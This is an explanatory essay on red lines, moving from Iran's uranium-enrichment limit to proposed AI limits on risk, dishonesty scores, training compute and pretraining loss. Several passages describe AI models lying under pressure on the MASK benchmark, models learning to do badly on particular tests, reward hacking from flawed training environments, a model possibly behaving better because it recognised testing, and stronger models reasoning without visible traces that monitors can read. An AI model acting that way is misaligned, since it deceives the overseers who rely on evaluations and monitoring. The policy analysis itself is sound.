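In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He wanted the world to stop Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for a weapon. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a nuclear explosion. Reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs use about 90%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

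Netanyahu did not specify a weight in the speech. Diplomats and journalists took the line to be about 240 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment centrifuges process. At 20% enrichment, that amount contains about 32 kg of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as the rough amount needed for one bomb, so the line allowed for some losses.

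IAEA inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants, and the agency reported the stock every three months. The last column below is a calculation of what the stock would have been if Iran had converted none of it to other forms after August 2012.

| IAEA report | Total produced (kg) | Actual stock (kg) | Stock without further conversion (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 135 | 135 |
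| February 2013 | 280 | 167 | 182 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 182 | 226 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 186 | 275 |
| November 2013 | 410 | 196 | 312 |

Iran kept producing about 40 to 50 kg every three months, but the stock grew more and more slowly as it approached 240 kg because Iran was turning some of the material into uranium oxide to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Without that conversion, the stock would have crossed the line in mid-2013. Total production had already passed 240 kg by February, so whether Iran had crossed the line also depended on whether one counted everything it had produced or only the remaining stock.

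Converting uranium to oxide looks like a way to game Netanyahu's red line, but it partly served the line's purpose. Centrifuges can't process uranium oxide, so Iran would have had to convert it back before making a bomb. That would have taken time, and inspectors might have noticed. Iran had also converted a large amount before Netanyahu's speech, so the line can't be the only reason for the conversion.

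The stronger evidence that the red line failed is that Iran added centrifuges, which the line didn't cover. Between August 2012 and November 2013, Iran went from about 12,000 installed centrifuges to about 19,000, including about a thousand of a faster type. With more centrifuges, it could turn the same stock of enriched uranium into bomb material sooner. Netanyahu himself warned in July 2013 that faster centrifuges would let Iran jump across the line.

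Iran never crossed the red line. In November 2013 it agreed with six world powers to stop enriching uranium above 5% and get rid of its 20% stock, which peaked at about 209 kg in January 2014 and was gone by July. Both sanctions and the threat of an Israeli attack had pushed Iran towards that agreement, and we can't separate their effects from one case. Iran seems to have respected the limit while it kept building the means to make it irrelevant.

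The 2015 nuclear agreement closed both gaps. It limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%, and counted oxide and other chemical forms towards the total. It also capped the number of centrifuges and gave inspectors continuous access. Even so, the parties argued about measurement. In 2016 they agreed to exclude from the total some uranium that they judged impossible to recover from waste.

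The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, so Iran had less to lose by breaking it. On 1 July 2019 inspectors verified that Iran's stock had passed the 300 kg limit, as Iran had announced it would. The UN's sanctions didn't return until September 2025. By then Iran had produced more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. Inspectors could establish the day Iran crossed the limit, but they had no power to make anyone respond.

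### Limits on estimated risk

A red line for AI could be a maximum level of risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive already uses this approach for industrial sites. Under its guidance, the risk from a site is intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds one in 5,000 per year.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, propose that AI companies also state how much risk they will accept, in terms of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose a company decides never to release a model that would cause more than 20 expected deaths a year through biological weapons. It multiplies four estimates, all invented here:

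| Input | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try to make such a weapon each year | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Share that would get real help from the model despite its safeguards | 10% | 2% to 50% |
| Increase in each helped group's chance of success | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200 |
| Deaths if a group succeeds | 10,000 | 2,000 to 50,000 |

The best guesses give 10 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 expected deaths a year. This is below the limit of 20, so the company may release the model. But each input could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If all four are at the low end, the result is 0.016 deaths a year, and if all are at the high end, it is 6,250. Independent errors would partly cancel out, narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 250, but the limit is well inside even that range.

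Small changes to the inputs are enough to reverse the decision. An analyst who set every input 20% higher would get 20.7 deaths and forbid the model. Without an accident record like aviation's, nobody could prove either her figures or the company's lower ones wrong.

Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies use the risk limit to help choose capability thresholds, and then base release decisions mostly on capability tests rather than on such estimates. In the example, a limit of 20 deaths allows the chance of success to rise by 20 ÷ (10 × 0.1 × 10,000), or 1 in 500. The company could then ask what result in a trial with novices would correspond to that increase.

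The trial can't determine that directly, since it measures the quality of written plans, and three of the four inputs are still guesses. The advantage is that the company has to write the guesses down before it knows how its model will score. A critic can then challenge the assumption that only 10% of groups would get past the safeguards.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a red line on a test score in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than one time in two on MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. xAI chose it as a check on loss of control, presumably because people find it harder to control a model that lies to them.

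Testers first ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes. They then pressure it to say something else, for example by casting it as the press officer for a company with a faulty product. If its answer contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie.

xAI's framework doesn't derive the value of one in two from any estimate of harm. When Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *The MASK Benchmark*, the models they tested lied in roughly a quarter to nearly two-thirds of cases, and an earlier Grok model was among the worst. One in two was therefore near the middle of what existing models did, and a developer could meet it without a large improvement.

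xAI's later models moved closer to the 50% limit. The company reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, which it released in November 2025. The red line had no effect because the rate was still below 50%, but a trigger at 45% would at least have forced the company to look into the increase.

A 1,000-question test cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 49% from one of 50%. A model whose true rate was 51% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. If its developer ran five tests with fresh questions and reported only the lowest score, the model would pass about 78% of the time. A red line on a test score should therefore specify how many times the developer may run the test, and require the upper end of the margin of error to fall below the threshold.

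xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, adopted the limit voluntarily before California's SB 53 took effect. As with other companies' triggers, SB 53 makes the limit binding only if it is in the company's published framework, which the company can still change.

### Caps on training compute

Several groups have drafted international agreements that would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of proposals, four of which give numbers. Those four come from Scher and colleagues (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre (2025), and Miotti and colleagues (2025).

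| Proposal | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for later training of an existing model | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No separate figure |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. GPT-4 would exceed the two lower caps but not the two higher ones. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, stayed below 10^27, so the highest cap would not have forbidden any publicly known model.

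The proposed caps differ mostly because their aims differ. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence prematurely, so they chose a cap below models that already exist. A cap of 10^27 operations allows models larger than those known today and is meant to stop the ones that come after them. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^27 operations now will take 10^24 in about six and a half years. If it halves every four months, the same drop will take a little over three years. A cap that starts high therefore has to fall to keep forbidding the same abilities.

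Drafters don't always say whether they mean a threshold as a ban. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, classes the 10^25 figure in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues as a strict limit, and the proposal does aim to prevent larger training runs. But one of its passages describes 10^25 as a ceiling that would "trigger higher scrutiny" if crossed. A government that signed such a text would need to know whether it had agreed to examine models above the threshold or to ban them.

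A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because a violator needs fewer chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their large cooling equipment makes them easy to spot. A facility with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

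Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of it. Hidden facilities would then need the following times to reach each cap:

| Chips | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A thousand hidden chips could exceed the strictest cap within a month but could not practically reach the highest one. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor very small groups of chips, starting at the equivalent of 16 H100s. That helps with new chips, which inspectors can track from the few factories that make them, but it doesn't find chips that someone already owns and is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips have no known owner, and they can't rule out a deliberately concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

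Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that rules will be ignored unless they are enforced, and that enforcement without verification encourages secret evasion. Their remedy includes chips designed to stop at a set number of operations, but some of the hardware isn't ready yet.

Caps on single training runs also leave out the compute that companies use for experiments. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead restrict all the compute a company uses to improve AI. Companies would then have a reason to relabel that work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does would prevent this, but they prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety work. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress.

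### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Compute has become a poor guide to capability as training methods have improved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers adopt common limits based instead on how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

Testers run the model on text it was not trained on and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always assigns the actual next token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to guessing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

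OpenAI measured its models on its own internal computer code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the figures with the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

| Model | Loss | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
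| A newer model | About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | Further "transformative" abilities, which Pachocki can't predict |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the right token a probability of 37%. At a loss of 0.76 the probability is 47%, and at 0.70 it would be about 50%. Pachocki reports that after OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread, even though the change in probability sounds small. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027.

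Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. Each limit would therefore be a conditional red line. Pachocki hasn't said what the first value should be. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had already reached 0.732, nearly halfway from the public GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70.

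Loss has advantages as a red line metric. Unlike benchmarks, which saturate, it has kept distinguishing better models from worse ones for years. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, so they could stop before that training turns a predictor into a capable agent. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

Pachocki himself named four weaknesses: different developers' figures are hard to compare, the loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and its lowest possible value is unknown. The last weakness affects where to set a limit. Loss can't reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable. Cutting it from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 55% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.65, but only 13% if it is 0.3.

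*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers either. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on each of ten questions. It gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.51. Another model gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 1% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.47.

### Kaplan's three objections

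In his reply, published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His best evidence concerns the improvements that loss misses. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which METR also used. 机器之心 gives both sets of figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
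|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher because of reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

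In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

The GPT-4.5 example compares a finished reasoning model with one that still had room to improve, because OpenAI trained o3 heavily to reason and didn't do the same with GPT-4.5. A developer can add reinforcement learning to a strong pretrained model later, so stopping GPT-4.5 first is less absurd than it looks if the limit is meant to control how capable a model could become. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities". A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable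 too.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Loss is hard to manipulate when a company wants a good score, but a cap gives it a reason to want a worse one. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could change the last stage of pretraining or add other training goals that raise the loss, and still have an equally useful model after reinforcement learning.

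*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a model could escape a limit on loss. A model that never writes the letter Z would give any token containing Z a probability of zero. Its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler version would be enough to escape the limit. If such tokens make up one in 1,000 and the model gives each a probability of one in a billion, they add about 20.7 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then have a measured loss of 0.71 and comply with a minimum of 0.70.

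An auditor who read the training code and data might catch this, but some cases would be ambiguous. For example, a company may train a model to predict several tokens at once because that works better, and this may raise the model's ordinary loss. Larsen and colleagues aren't sure anyone could tell whether that was gaming.

Kaplan also argues that limiting pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous. A flawed reward can teach a model the wrong behaviour, as it did in the boat-racing game. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

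He supports this with automated tests of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained model got stronger:

| Model | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weaker evidence than the comparison of losses and scores. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim. To do that, Anthropic would have to take a weaker pretrained model, give it much more reinforcement learning until it matched Fable's abilities, and compare the two models' behaviour.

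Stronger pretraining has its own danger. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. He may be right, but that is only a reason to limit reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

### Why the two companies' figures don't match

OpenAI's published losses range from about 0.99 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for its strongest internal model. Each company tests on its own data, and some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others, so these figures don't show that the first Claude predicted text better than every OpenAI model.

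The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the page into 120 tokens and the other into 180, they report losses of 0.75 and 0.50 per token. A shared rule against losses below 0.70 would make only the second model illegal. The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because it changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

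Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem if everyone used the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could assemble a shared test set fairly easily. The body would have to keep the texts secret. Otherwise developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the results would no longer measure how well their models predict unseen text.

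A temporary freeze wouldn't need a shared scale. Each company could measure loss in its own way and promise not to train a model with a lower loss than its current best. But the leading company's rivals might refuse, because a freeze would let it keep its lead.

### What Kaplan proposes instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other measures alongside it, including a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted this arrangement. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

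A limit on capability would catch o3, which a limit on loss would miss. Kaplan argues that it would also be harder to game, because a company that wanted a low score would have to make its product worse or lie about it. This may not hold, since a model can learn to do badly on particular tests while remaining useful to customers. That possibility is one reason for putting evaluators inside companies.

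The other measures are harder to turn into a red line. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, for example, was so wide that if the limit were 2.5 times the earlier pace, people could use the same evidence to argue that it had or had not been crossed. Loss can be measured much more precisely. If regulators combined several measures in one limit, they would have to specify which of them would be enough on its own to prohibit a model.

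A rule could forbid any model with a loss below 0.89 *or* a score above 140. It would forbid o1 and o3 because of their scores and GPT-4.5 because of its loss, while allowing GPT-4o. The loss limit would stop a promising model before reinforcement learning, and the score limit would catch a model that reinforcement learning had made unexpectedly capable. Pachocki's original wording would allow such a rule, since he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Much of Kaplan's case is therefore against using loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose.

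Larsen and colleagues think even a simple limit on loss would do some good if a reasonable independent body judged compliance (Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one). They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while a limit was in force, and that companies could use them all at once when it ended. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every four to eight months, a developer could get 1.7 to 2.8 times as much from the same chips after a six-month pause. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, but a regulator can't measure that research with a number as simple as loss.
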